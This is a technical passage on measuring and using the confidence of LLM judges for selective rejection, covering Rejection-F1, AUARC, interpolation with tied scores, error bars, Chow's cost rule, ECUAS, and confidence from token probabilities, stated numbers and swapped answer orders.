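Rejection-F1 at X% is the F1 score on the most confident X% of verdicts, so Rejection-F1 at 80% is calculated after rejecting the least confident 20%. At 100% nothing is rejected, so every confidence score gives the same value for the same verdicts. AU-F1C is the area under the curve of Rejection-F1 against the share of verdicts kept. Ye and colleagues start the area at 30% because too few steps remain below that point. They call measures that assess the verdicts kept after rejection "selective performance scores".

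F1 curves for classifiers with rejection predate this use; *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* mentions them as a variant of the accuracy curve. F1-AUC is a different metric, from 2021, in which the positives are the correct predictions rather than the faulty items. According to Traub and colleagues, F1-AUC gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%.

Applied to the ten verdicts, Rejection-F1 behaves as follows:

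| Share kept | TP | FP | FN | TN | Faulty steps kept | Accuracy | Rejection-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.571 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 70% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.667 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 | undefined |

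F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.667 when step 7 is rejected, because the judge had correctly flagged that step as faulty. The rejection removes half of the true positives but only one right verdict among seven, so accuracy barely moves. Step 9 is a true negative, so rejecting it lowers accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75 and leaves F1 at 0.667.

The perfect score at 40% is based on one faulty step, which the judge correctly flagged. The other two faulty steps were rejected, including the one the judge had missed. Recall in Rejection-F1 is the share of the *kept* faulty steps that the judge found, so rejecting a missed error improves it. That is reasonable if a person then checks the rejected steps. If nobody does, two of the three faulty steps go unreported, and the metric doesn't reflect this. At 20%, no faulty steps or flags remain, so F1 becomes 0/0.

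For the ten verdicts, the area under the curve from 30% upwards is 0.525 when the points are joined by straight lines. The range is 0.70 wide, so the area can be at most 0.70, and the average F1 is 0.525/0.70 = 0.75. Ye and colleagues also seem to report the area without dividing it by the width of the range, since their random baseline has an AU-F1C of 0.279, almost exactly 0.70 times the unfiltered F1 of 0.40. A reader who mistook 0.279 for an average F1 would think random rejection had made the judge much worse.

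F1 also changes with the proportion of faulty steps, even when the judge's ability doesn't. The accuracy of 77.4% and F1 of 0.40 that Ye and colleagues report imply that their judge found about 87 of the 129 faulty steps and wrongly flagged about 218 of the 1,023 sound ones. Suppose that rejecting low-confidence verdicts doubles the proportion of faulty steps among those that remain, from 11.2% to 22.4%, and the judge still finds 67% of the faulty steps and flags 21% of the sound ones. F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.56, while accuracy falls from 77% to 76%. The Rejection-F1 curve would show a large gain even though the accepted verdicts had become slightly less reliable.

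Something like this may have happened in their experiment. The P(True) score, which uses the probability that the judge assigns to its own verdict being true, had an AUROC of 0.329, far worse than chance, but an AU-F1C of 0.302, above the random baseline. A shift in the class balance is a plausible explanation, though the published averages can't confirm it.

The shift can also go the other way. In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) plotted precision and recall against the share of cases accepted, using data from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. As the classifiers rejected more cases, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. They conclude that accuracy overstates performance on unbalanced data, and they expect F1 to behave like precision and recall.

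Both patterns are easy to diagnose if papers report the class balance of the kept verdicts, at minimum as the number of faulty steps at each share kept. Reporting the four counts in the table is better, because readers can then compute accuracy, precision, recall and F1 themselves. Hasler and Fischer (2024), in *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, draw these counts as stacked bands across acceptance rates. In their artificial example, accuracy was nearly flat until the classifier accepted fewer than 30% of the samples, and then rose sharply. The bands showed that accuracy rose because the classifier was rejecting false alarms for the smaller class while keeping the correct detections of that class.

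### Tied confidences

The curves above assume that every verdict has a different confidence, but language models that state their confidence as a number often repeat the same few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence as a percentage. The model used only eight percentages, and gave 95% for more than half of the reviews.

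Such sparse scores leave users few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels gave 97.9% accuracy, but a user who wanted 98% had to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. When the researchers replaced the stated number with an average of its possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, the model produced 630 distinct values on the same reviews, and rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

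Ties also make AUARC depend on how the software interpolates between thresholds. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with a straight line, while stepwise interpolation holds the accuracy constant until the next threshold. The difference is largest at the end of the curve. Accuracy is undefined when the user rejects everything, and Nadeem and colleagues set it to 100% there by convention. If the ten verdicts all had the same confidence, the only real point would be an accuracy of 0.70 with nothing rejected. A straight line from there to the conventional endpoint gives an AUARC of 0.85, only slightly below the 0.89 that the original, informative scores get by the same method. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70 for the tied scores and 0.87 for the original ones.

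Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the effect on five ways of getting confidence from Qwen3-32B and averaged the results over four classification datasets. In consistency sampling, the model gives a label four times, and the confidence is the share of answers that agree. In top-2 verbalisation, the model gives two guesses and states a confidence for each. Verbalisation sampling averages the model's stated confidence over four answers.

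| Confidence score | AUARC, linear | Rank | AUARC, stepwise | Rank | Share of answers with the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 | 92% |
| Top-2 verbalisation | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 | 93% |
| Verbalisation sampling | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 | 45% |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 | 0% |

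Linear interpolation overrates consistency sampling. Four samples allow at most four levels of agreement, so a large group of answers ties at the top, and interpolating across that group treats the method as if it could sort those answers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities weren't available, consistency sampling fell from first to last of four methods when linear interpolation was removed. The public code of several earlier papers uses linear interpolation, so some published rankings of scores with few distinct values probably need recalculating.

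They recommend stepwise interpolation, which is right for a user who applies a strict threshold but slightly too pessimistic for one who will accept a random part of a tied group. For the second user, the expected number of accepted errors grows in proportion to the number of verdicts taken from the group, so the generalised risk curve is a straight line between thresholds. Linear interpolation is therefore correct for AUGRC, and it gives a constant confidence score exactly the value expected from random ranking. Under either rule, it is a mistake to break ties by the order of items in the file, because a constant score will appear to rank the items well if the easy ones are listed first.

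Ties among the most confident items do the most harm, because no threshold can separate them. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to a question vary. For Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was a respectable 0.844. Yet many answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of about zero. On biomedical questions answered by Ministral 8B, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. These scores were for answers rather than a judge's verdicts, but the same problem arises whenever a judge repeats a wrong verdict in every sample.

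### Error bars at low coverage

The left end of a risk-coverage curve often shows the lowest risk, but it is estimated from the fewest verdicts. The first four of the ten verdicts are all correct, so the selective risk at 40% coverage is zero. But a judge that is wrong 52% of the time would still get four verdicts in a row right about one time in twenty. With no errors among $m$ accepted verdicts, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is $1-0.05^{1/m}$, or roughly $3/m$. It takes 59 accepted verdicts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

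When there are some errors, a binomial interval such as Wilson's also shows roughly how uncertain the risk estimate is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 verdicts and the user keeps the most confident 100, of which two are wrong. The selective risk is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 7%. If two confidence scores have risks of 2% and 4% at that coverage, this evidence alone isn't enough to tell which is better.

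Areas and F1 scores have no simple formula for the interval, so the usual method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, then sorts it again by confidence and recomputes the whole curve. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each coverage form the error bar. Traub and colleagues used 500 samples to check that the changed rankings under AUGRC were not due to chance in the test data. To compare two scores for the same judge, the researcher computes both on each resampled set and examines the distribution of the difference, because the same hard items affect both. The bootstrap is unreliable where the original data show no errors. If a long run of the most confident verdicts is right, nearly every resample shows zero risk there and the error bar has no width, so the binomial limit is more reliable.

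The 1,152 steps that Ye and colleagues used come from solutions to 150 problems, with about eight steps each. Steps from one solution are not independent, so the resampling has to draw whole problems instead of single steps. This gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately. The error bars that Ye and colleagues published show the variation over five runs with different random seeds on the same steps. They therefore measure the effect of the judge's own randomness, but not how the result might change with other problems.

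How precisely F1 can be estimated depends on the number of faulty steps, which are few, rather than on the total number of steps. At 30% coverage Ye and colleagues would have 346 steps left, of which only about 39 would be faulty if the class balance stayed the same. A confidence score that favours "no error" verdicts could leave far fewer faulty steps. It makes sense to set the lower end of the curve before looking at the results, using a minimum number of faulty steps instead of a percentage, and to start every method's area at the same point. Neighbouring points on a curve share most of their verdicts, so a method's leads at 60%, 65% and 70% coverage are not independent evidence that it is better.

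## Metrics that price errors and rejections

A rejection curve shows how many errors remain at each coverage, but not which point on the curve is best. That depends on how much worse an undetected error is than a rejection. In its simplest form, Chow's approach assigns a loss of 1 to accepting a wrong verdict, 0 to accepting a right one, and $\gamma$ to rejecting any verdict. If a wrong verdict does 20 dollars of damage and a person can recheck a rejected one for 2 dollars, $\gamma$ is 2/20 = 0.10.

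### Chow's rule

Suppose a verdict has probability $p$ of being wrong. The two options then have these expected costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{accept}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{reject}] = \gamma.$$

The cheaper choice is to reject when $p > \gamma$ and to accept otherwise. Over many verdicts, the user pays 1 for each wrong verdict accepted and $\gamma$ for each rejection, so

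$$\text{expected cost} = \text{selective risk} \times \text{coverage} + \gamma\,(1-\text{coverage}).$$

Rejecting everything costs $\gamma$ per verdict, so using the judge saves $\gamma$ minus the expected cost, which equals coverage × ($\gamma$ − selective risk). The judge is therefore worth using only if its selective risk, the error rate among accepted verdicts, is below $\gamma$.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so users substitute the judge's uncertainty score for it. The table shows the resulting cost per verdict for the ten verdicts from the earlier example.

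| Rule | $\gamma = 0.3$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reject everything | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chow's rule, original confidence | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Chow's rule after temperature scaling, $T=2$ | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Best threshold in hindsight | 0.18 | 0.06 |

At $\gamma = 0.3$ the rule accepts eight verdicts, two of them wrong, and rejects two, for a cost of (2 + 2 × 0.3)/10 = 0.26. At $\gamma = 0.1$ it accepts six, one of them wrong, and rejects four, for a cost of 0.14, which is higher than the 0.1 cost of rejecting all ten.

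The problem is that the judge is overconfident. Its six accepted verdicts have an average uncertainty of about 0.05, but one of them is wrong. The ranking is not at fault, since accepting only the four most confident verdicts would have given a cost of 0.06. Temperature scaling keeps the same ranking and still brings the cost below that of rejecting everything.

A missed error often matters more than a false alarm. Estienne and colleagues account for this by choosing the verdict with the lowest expected cost, then rejecting it if that cost exceeds $\gamma$. Suppose a missed error costs 1, a false alarm 0.2 and a rejection 0.1. If a solution step has a 30% chance of being faulty, passing it has an expected cost of 0.3 and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Flagging is the better verdict even though the step is probably sound, but the rule rejects it because 0.14 exceeds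 the rejection cost of 0.1.

It is safer to apply the confidence threshold in software than to ask the model to apply it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test in which models scored 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only at a confidence of at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ rose, the models' stated confidence stayed stable, but they kept answering even when abstaining had the higher expected score.

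*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) reports a similar result when the prompt states the required confidence, 65% or 85%. Qwen3-14B still answered 79% of 2,000 trivia questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. An external filter that applied the same thresholds to the model's calibrated confidence accepted 20%, with an error rate of 23%.

### Averaging over the price

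A developer who publishes a judge usually doesn't know each user's $\gamma$. Users may also struggle to set $\gamma$ themselves when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as harm to patients and hours of staff time. Estienne and colleagues therefore average Chow's cost over many values of $\gamma$ and call the result ECUAS, the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems.

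Like the Brier score, Chow's cost averaged over $\gamma$ is a strictly proper scoring rule, so stating any probability other than the true one raises the expected cost. At a single $\gamma$, Chow's cost is proper but not strictly so, because stating the true error probability minimises the expected cost but other probabilities can give the same minimum. With $\gamma = 0.3$, for example, the user accepts a verdict at the same cost whether its confidence is 0.75 or 0.99. The average cost differs between these two confidences because some users would accept the verdict at 0.99 but reject it at 0.75.

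To see how the average works, take a verdict with uncertainty $u$, and let $W$ be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Users with $\gamma$ below $u$ reject it and pay $\gamma$, while the others accept it and pay $W$. If $w(\gamma)$ is the weight given to each price, the total is

$$C_w = \int_0^{u}\gamma\,w(\gamma)\,d\gamma \;+\; W\int_u^{u_M} w(\gamma)\,d\gamma.$$

Here $u_M$ is the largest possible uncertainty, which is $1 - 1/K$ for a judge with $K$ options. Estienne and colleagues use the weights $w_n(\gamma) = \alpha_n\gamma^{n-1}$, with $\alpha_n = (n+1)/u_M^{\,n+1}$, which gives

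$$C_n = \left(\frac{u}{u_M}\right)^{n+1} + \frac{\alpha_n}{n}\left(u_M^{\,n} - u^n\right)W \quad (n>0), \qquad C_0 = \frac{1}{u_M}\left(u + W\ln\frac{u_M}{u}\right).$$

ECUAS$_n$ is the mean of $C_n$ over the test set, and lower is better. Rejecting everything always scores 1.

The parameter $n$ determines which values of $\gamma$ count most. At $n=1$ all values have equal weight. At $n=0$ the weight is proportional to $1/\gamma$, which favours users for whom a rejection does little harm compared with an error. As $n$ grows, the weight moves to users who accept almost everything, and the metric approaches a multiple of the ordinary error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend $n=0$ when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

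For a judge with two options, ECUAS$_1$ is four times the Brier score, because setting $u_M = 1/2$ gives $4u^2$ for a right verdict and $4(1-u)^2$ for a wrong one. The judge's Brier score is therefore its average loss under Chow's rule when $\gamma$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. For the ten verdicts that average is 0.189, compared with 0.25 for rejecting everything, so the judge is useful on average even though it does harm at $\gamma = 0.1$.

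| Confidence | AURC | ECUAS$_0$ | ECUAS$_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.128 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Temperature scaling, $T=2$ | 0.128 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Constant 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Both versions of ECUAS reflect the gain from temperature scaling, which AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, does not. Assigning the same confidence to every judgement can produce a misleadingly good calibration error, but not a misleadingly good score on either version of ECUAS.

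The logarithm makes ECUAS$_0$ very sensitive to confident errors. For a judge with two options, a wrong verdict with confidence 0.92 adds 3.8 to the total before averaging, and one with confidence 0.999 adds 12.4. At a confidence of exactly 1 the penalty is infinite, so the software has to cap it, and the choice of cap can determine the result for judges that often report near-certainty. A mistaken reference label on a very confident verdict adds the same penalty as a real error.

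### What the averaged costs reveal

Estienne and colleagues tested ECUAS on classifiers and on language models that answered questions. They divided each classifier's score by that of a naive system that always reports the overall class frequencies, so a score of 1 means the classifier is no better than the naive system. For VGG19, an image classifier with 100 classes, recalibration improved ECUAS$_0$ from 0.97 to 0.50 but slightly worsened AURC, from 0.082 to 0.092. By ECUAS$_0$, the original confidences were almost useless to someone applying Chow's rule, a problem that AURC did not reveal.

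The choice of $n$ can also change which system looks best. On a ten-class image task, VGG19 made fewer errors than a much smaller network, ResNet20, but was more overconfident. ResNet20 had the better ECUAS$_0$ (0.24 against 0.31), and VGG19 had the better ECUAS$_1$ (0.127 against 0.141).

The language model experiment used 455 trivia questions with answers checked by hand, because automatic labels were often wrong and the mistakes changed the ranking of systems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and the probability of the answer's text had nearly the same AURC, 0.024 and 0.025. But ECUAS$_0$ was 0.46 for stated confidence and 0.27 for text probability. Only about 50 of the answers were wrong, so a few confident errors could account for much of the gap.

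*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same metric from a different starting point. It fixes the reward for a right answer at 1 and sets the penalty for a wrong one at $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence the user requires. Averaged evenly over $t$, an answer with confidence $s$ scores $s$ if right and $s + \ln(1-s)$ if wrong. This Behavioral Alignment Score equals 1 minus ECUAS$_0$ for an unlimited number of possible answers. An even average over $t$ becomes a $1/\gamma$ weighting when the penalty for an error is fixed instead of the reward, so no way of averaging over users is neutral.

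Wu and colleagues asked twelve language models to state their confidence in their answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium scored almost the same on the usual measures, with accuracies of about 20%, calibration errors of 68.1% and 68.8%, and AURCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence near 1.

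Recalibration on held-out questions raised Llama's score to 0.02, only slightly better than the 0 for never answering. The confidences were no longer harmful but still of little use, as one would expect when they barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether the scores must be probabilities

Estienne and colleagues object that AURC does not measure calibration, which matters because users who compare a score with $\gamma$ are treating it as a probability. If the scores are miscalibrated, this comparison leads to worse decisions, as in the example of the ten verdicts.

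However, scores don't need to be meaningful as probabilities to be useful for rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* considers three kinds of user: one who knows the cost of rejection, one who wants the greatest coverage within a risk limit, and one who wants the lowest risk at a given coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that the best strategy for all three accepts cases whose expected loss is below some threshold and rejects those above it, with a random choice at the boundary if necessary. A score that ranks cases by expected loss is enough to build this rule, and anyone with labelled verdicts can look for the threshold that gives the lowest cost. Estienne and colleagues concede that their metrics may not suit users who set thresholds empirically and don't need interpretable scores.

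The right metric therefore depends on how the user will set the threshold. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) had already shown this for classifiers without rejection. It compared a model that ranked cases well but had poor probabilities (AUROC 0.79, Brier score 0.33) with one that ranked them less well but had better probabilities (0.67 and 0.24). Using the scores as probabilities gave the first model an expected loss of 0.328 and the second 0.231. Setting the threshold to label a chosen share of cases positive, which uses only the order of the scores and ignores their scale, reversed the result, with losses of 0.188 and 0.248.

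Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) generalize the case against ranking metrics in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a metric decision-aligned if it ranks all sets of predictions in the same order as some weighting of possible costs would. They prove that AUROC for detecting errors, calibration error and the area under a retention curve (essentially AURC) can't be decision-aligned when the cost of each item depends only on that item's own score. In these metrics, the effect of changing one item's confidence depends on the confidences of all the others.

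Their condition holds for Chow's rule with a known $\gamma$, but not for a user who keeps the most confident 80% of verdicts, because whether that user keeps a given verdict depends on the other verdicts. AURC remains a sensible metric for such users.

Schneider and colleagues also criticise common proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, for weighting all costs equally. They propose weights that reflect plausible uses. If rechecking a verdict costs between 5% and 20% as much as an error, for instance, one can average Chow's cost over that range. The ten verdicts then cost 0.134 each with their original confidences and 0.099 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.125 for rejecting everything. In the one case study they report in detail, on bids in an electricity market, the rank correlation between their metrics and actual payoffs had a median of only 0.16 across repeated tests,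 although no conventional metric did better.

The two positions are more similar than they seem, because finding the best threshold for every $\gamma$ amounts to recalibrating the scores. For the ten verdicts, it is best to accept four when $\gamma$ is below 1/3, seven when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nine when it is between 1/2 and 1. Isotonic regression on the same data gives the first four verdicts an error probability of 0, the next three 1/3, the next two 1/2 and the last one 1, and these are the values of $\gamma$ at which the best threshold changes. In practice, the two positions differ in whether the developer recalibrates the scores once for all users or each user finds the best threshold for one value of $\gamma$.

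Calibration made a large difference in the experiment by Terven and colleagues. On trivia questions, the model's raw and calibrated confidences had the same AUROC of 0.779. However, the saving over rejecting everything, averaged over $\gamma = 0.35$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, was −0.075 per question with the raw confidences and +0.024 with the calibrated ones. At $\gamma = 0.15$, the calibrated filter accepted only two of the 2,000 answers. Training a separate model to recognise right answers also improved the ranking, raising AUROC to 0.852 and the average saving to 0.042.

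Calibration and tuned thresholds may not carry over to new material. Terven and colleagues applied the same filters, without refitting them, to another set of factual questions, NQ-Open. The trained model still ranked answers better than the original confidence did (0.787 against 0.648) and had a better Brier score, but its average saving was −0.012, slightly worse than rejecting everything. A judge calibrated on maths solutions and then used on essays could fail in the same way, and detecting the failure would require labelled essays.

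## Uncertainty from one or two judge calls

The confidences of the ten verdicts were invented, but those of a real judge have to be estimated. The methods that take the least compute use only the call that produces the verdict, or add one more call. They differ mainly in whether the user needs access to the judge's text, its token probabilities or its internal activations.

### Token probability

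A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If a judge answers "A" or "B", the user takes the two logits at the position of the verdict, $l_A$ and $l_B$, and ignores the other tokens:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}}, \qquad p(B) = 1 - p(A).$$

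The confidence is the larger of the two normalised label probabilities. Normalising over the labels matters because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. If a judge gives 0.54 to "A", 0.06 to "B" and 0.40 to openings such as "The", the raw 0.54 is close to chance, but the normalised confidence is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90.

Some users take the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, as the uncertainty score instead. With two labels, the entropy falls whenever the larger probability rises, so both scores reject verdicts in the same order. With three labels the order can differ, because verdicts with the same maximum probability can have different entropies. For example, the entropy is 0.69 for probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.04 for (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

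For *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues removed the request for an explanation from the judging prompt so that the verdict would be the first token. They tested four judges on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks. Token probability had AUROCs between 0.658 and 0.799, which is respectable for a score that requires no extra computation. It did much worse on JudgeBench, whose pairs contain one correct answer and one subtly wrong one, with AUROCs of 0.559 and 0.575 for the two judges tested. Those judges were right on only 60% of the pairs.

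Token probability is less reliable when the judge writes out its analysis before the verdict. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini give its verdicts in structured JSON, and 95% of its wrong verdicts on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia passages, had probabilities above 0.999. A plausible reason is that the judge has already stated its conclusion before it gives the verdict. The probability then reflects how predictable the verdict is given the analysis, and is only weak evidence of whether the analysis is right.

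Saturated scores can still be ranked as long as they differ, as 0.9991 and 0.9999 do. In Qi and colleagues' results, the saturated scores had an AUROC of 0.371 on SummEval, a set of news summaries to check against the articles, so the wrong verdicts tended to have the higher probabilities. Qi and colleagues describe these scores as a constant, but a constant would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Storing the scores as logarithms with plenty of digits is worthwhile, because rounding to three decimals would erase whatever information they hold.

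Many commercial models don't return token probabilities. Anthropic's API reference page, *Messages*, lists no parameter for requesting them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that these models had stopped returning token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to the reply, this was intended for all 3.X models.

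Whether OpenAI provides token probabilities depends on the model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still describes an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but warns that parameter support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. A thread on its user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support the option. Another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes empty results whenever structured JSON output is on. According to the reseller EvoLink, both of OpenAI's interfaces reject the option for GPT-6 Astra. In late 2026, token probability is therefore mainly usable with open-weight judges and some older commercial models.

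### Verbalised confidence

Users who see only the judge's text can ask the judge how confident it is. The *SCOPE* prompt adds one sentence: "Provide a score between 0.0 (total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty)." *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge to write out its reasoning, mention any doubts along the way, and then give a confidence score from 0 to 100. Both methods use a few extra tokens.

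Judges usually state high confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han et al., 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench and found that judges such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly stated confidences between 90% and 100%. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, and its calibration error was 0.39. When its confidence was taken from token probabilities instead, the error was 0.45. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77.4% of the pairs and had a calibration error of 0.12.

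Overconfidence alone could be corrected, but in pairwise judging, stated confidence often also fails to rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. Across the four judges and three benchmarks in *SCOPE*, its AUROC was between 0.450 and 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration error can be low even when the ranking is this poor, as it was for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench.

The worst case was Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to pick the better of two answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on all three benchmarks, probably because the judge wrote no number and the software filled in a default of 0.5. On MT-Bench, the judge was right 77.1% of the time and its calibration error was 0.271, which is what a constant confidence of 0.5 would produce. The other two benchmarks fit the same pattern.

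Verbalised confidence looks better in other experiments. Radharapu and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.468 to 0.692 on JudgeBench, with the highest for Qwen3-32B. In *SCOPE*, Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of only 0.430 on the same benchmark. Qwen3-32B is newer and larger, and it also reasoned before stating its confidence, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. However, Radharapu and colleagues found that calibration improved when the prompt encouraged the judge to reason about its uncertainty. It is therefore sensible to ask for the confidence after the reasoning, and to measure its AUROC on labelled verdicts before using it to reject judgements.

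*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small set of components inside the model that are insensitive to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them substantially improved calibration. The paper also cites earlier evidence that training on human preferences makes models more overconfident in what they state.

A judge's wording may indicate its uncertainty better than the confidence number it states. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and used a second model to rate the uncertainty in phrases such as "probably" and "might". These ratings had better calibration and AUROC than stated numbers or token probabilities. But the models were answering questions rather than judging, and the method needs an extra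 call to the second model. For small models, some of the benefit came from badly formatted answers, which were often wrong and which the second model rated as uncertain. Rejecting these answers is still useful, but this part of the benefit has little to do with hedging.

### Judging in both orders

A single call can't show whether the judge would change its verdict if the two answers swapped places. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges of search results that change their verdicts after a swap, yet give high token probabilities to both verdicts. Badshah and colleagues designed bidirectional preference entropy to detect such cases, and they use it as the uncertainty score in their method for setting rejection thresholds.

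The user runs the judge twice, once in each order, and reads the token probabilities both times. Let $p_{\text{fwd}}$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer $r_A$ when it comes first, and $p_{\text{rev}}$ the probability that it prefers the same answer when it comes second. In the second call $r_A$ carries the label "B", so $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability of the token "B". The score is the entropy of the average:

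$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_{\text{fwd}} + p_{\text{rev}}}{2}, \qquad s = -\bigl[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\bigr].$$

The verdict is $r_A$ if $\bar{p}$ is above 0.5 and the other answer if it is below.

Suppose the judge prefers $r_A$ with probability 0.9 in the first order and 0.3 in the second. Both times it favours whichever answer comes first, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The average is 0.6, so the verdict is still $r_A$, but the confidence is only 0.6. The entropy is

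$$s = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.673,$$

close to the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The first call alone would have an entropy of 0.325. A user who accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.80 would have accepted it after one call and would reject it after two.

Any gain over a single call comes from the averaging, not the entropy. As with a single call, the entropy ranks verdicts in the same order as the larger of $\bar{p}$ and $1-\bar{p}$, so leaving it out would not affect the AUROC. Averaging also loses information about how much the two orders disagree. A judge that gives 0.6 in both orders gets the same score as one that gives 0.9 and 0.3, although the first is consistently unsure and the second is biased by position.

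An older alternative, swap-and-vote, makes the same two calls but measures confidence only by whether the two verdicts agree. It needs no token probabilities, but because two votes can only agree or disagree, it offers only one threshold between accepting everything and rejecting everything. The table gives the AUROCs from *SCOPE* for token probability from one call, swap-and-vote, and bidirectional preference entropy, in that order.

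| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.658 / 0.656 / 0.685 | 0.727 / 0.673 / 0.744 | 0.709 / 0.695 / 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.704 / 0.679 / 0.777 | 0.739 / 0.704 / 0.809 | 0.697 / 0.680 / 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.706 / 0.706 / 0.729 | 0.799 / 0.768 / 0.822 | 0.732 / 0.716 / 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.741 / 0.717 / 0.744 | 0.752 / 0.726 / 0.761 | 0.735 / 0.720 / 0.736 |
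| Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.706 / 0.696 / 0.710 | 0.816 / 0.780 / 0.795 | 0.711 / 0.699 / 0.703 |

The comparison with swap-and-vote is cleaner because both methods give the same verdicts. Bidirectional preference entropy ranked those verdicts better in all 15 cases, so the strength of each preference is evidently useful information that is lost in a vote. Swap-and-vote never beat the single-call probability in this table, even though it uses twice as many judge calls.

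The gain in AUROC over token probability from a second call depends heavily on the judge. It is between 0.047 and 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B but at most 0.009 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is within the sampling error of about 0.01 for 2,000 pairs. For Skywork-Critic, the second call lowered the AUROC on RewardBench and Chatbot Arena.

Judging in both orders also changes some verdicts, so AUROC doesn't capture the whole effect. For the four general-purpose judges, accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by up to five percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench. AUGRC, the average share of all verdicts that are wrong and accepted, improved because both accuracy and AUROC did. On MT-Bench it fell from about 0.086 to 0.067 for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 0.078 to 0.073 for Llama-3.1-70B.

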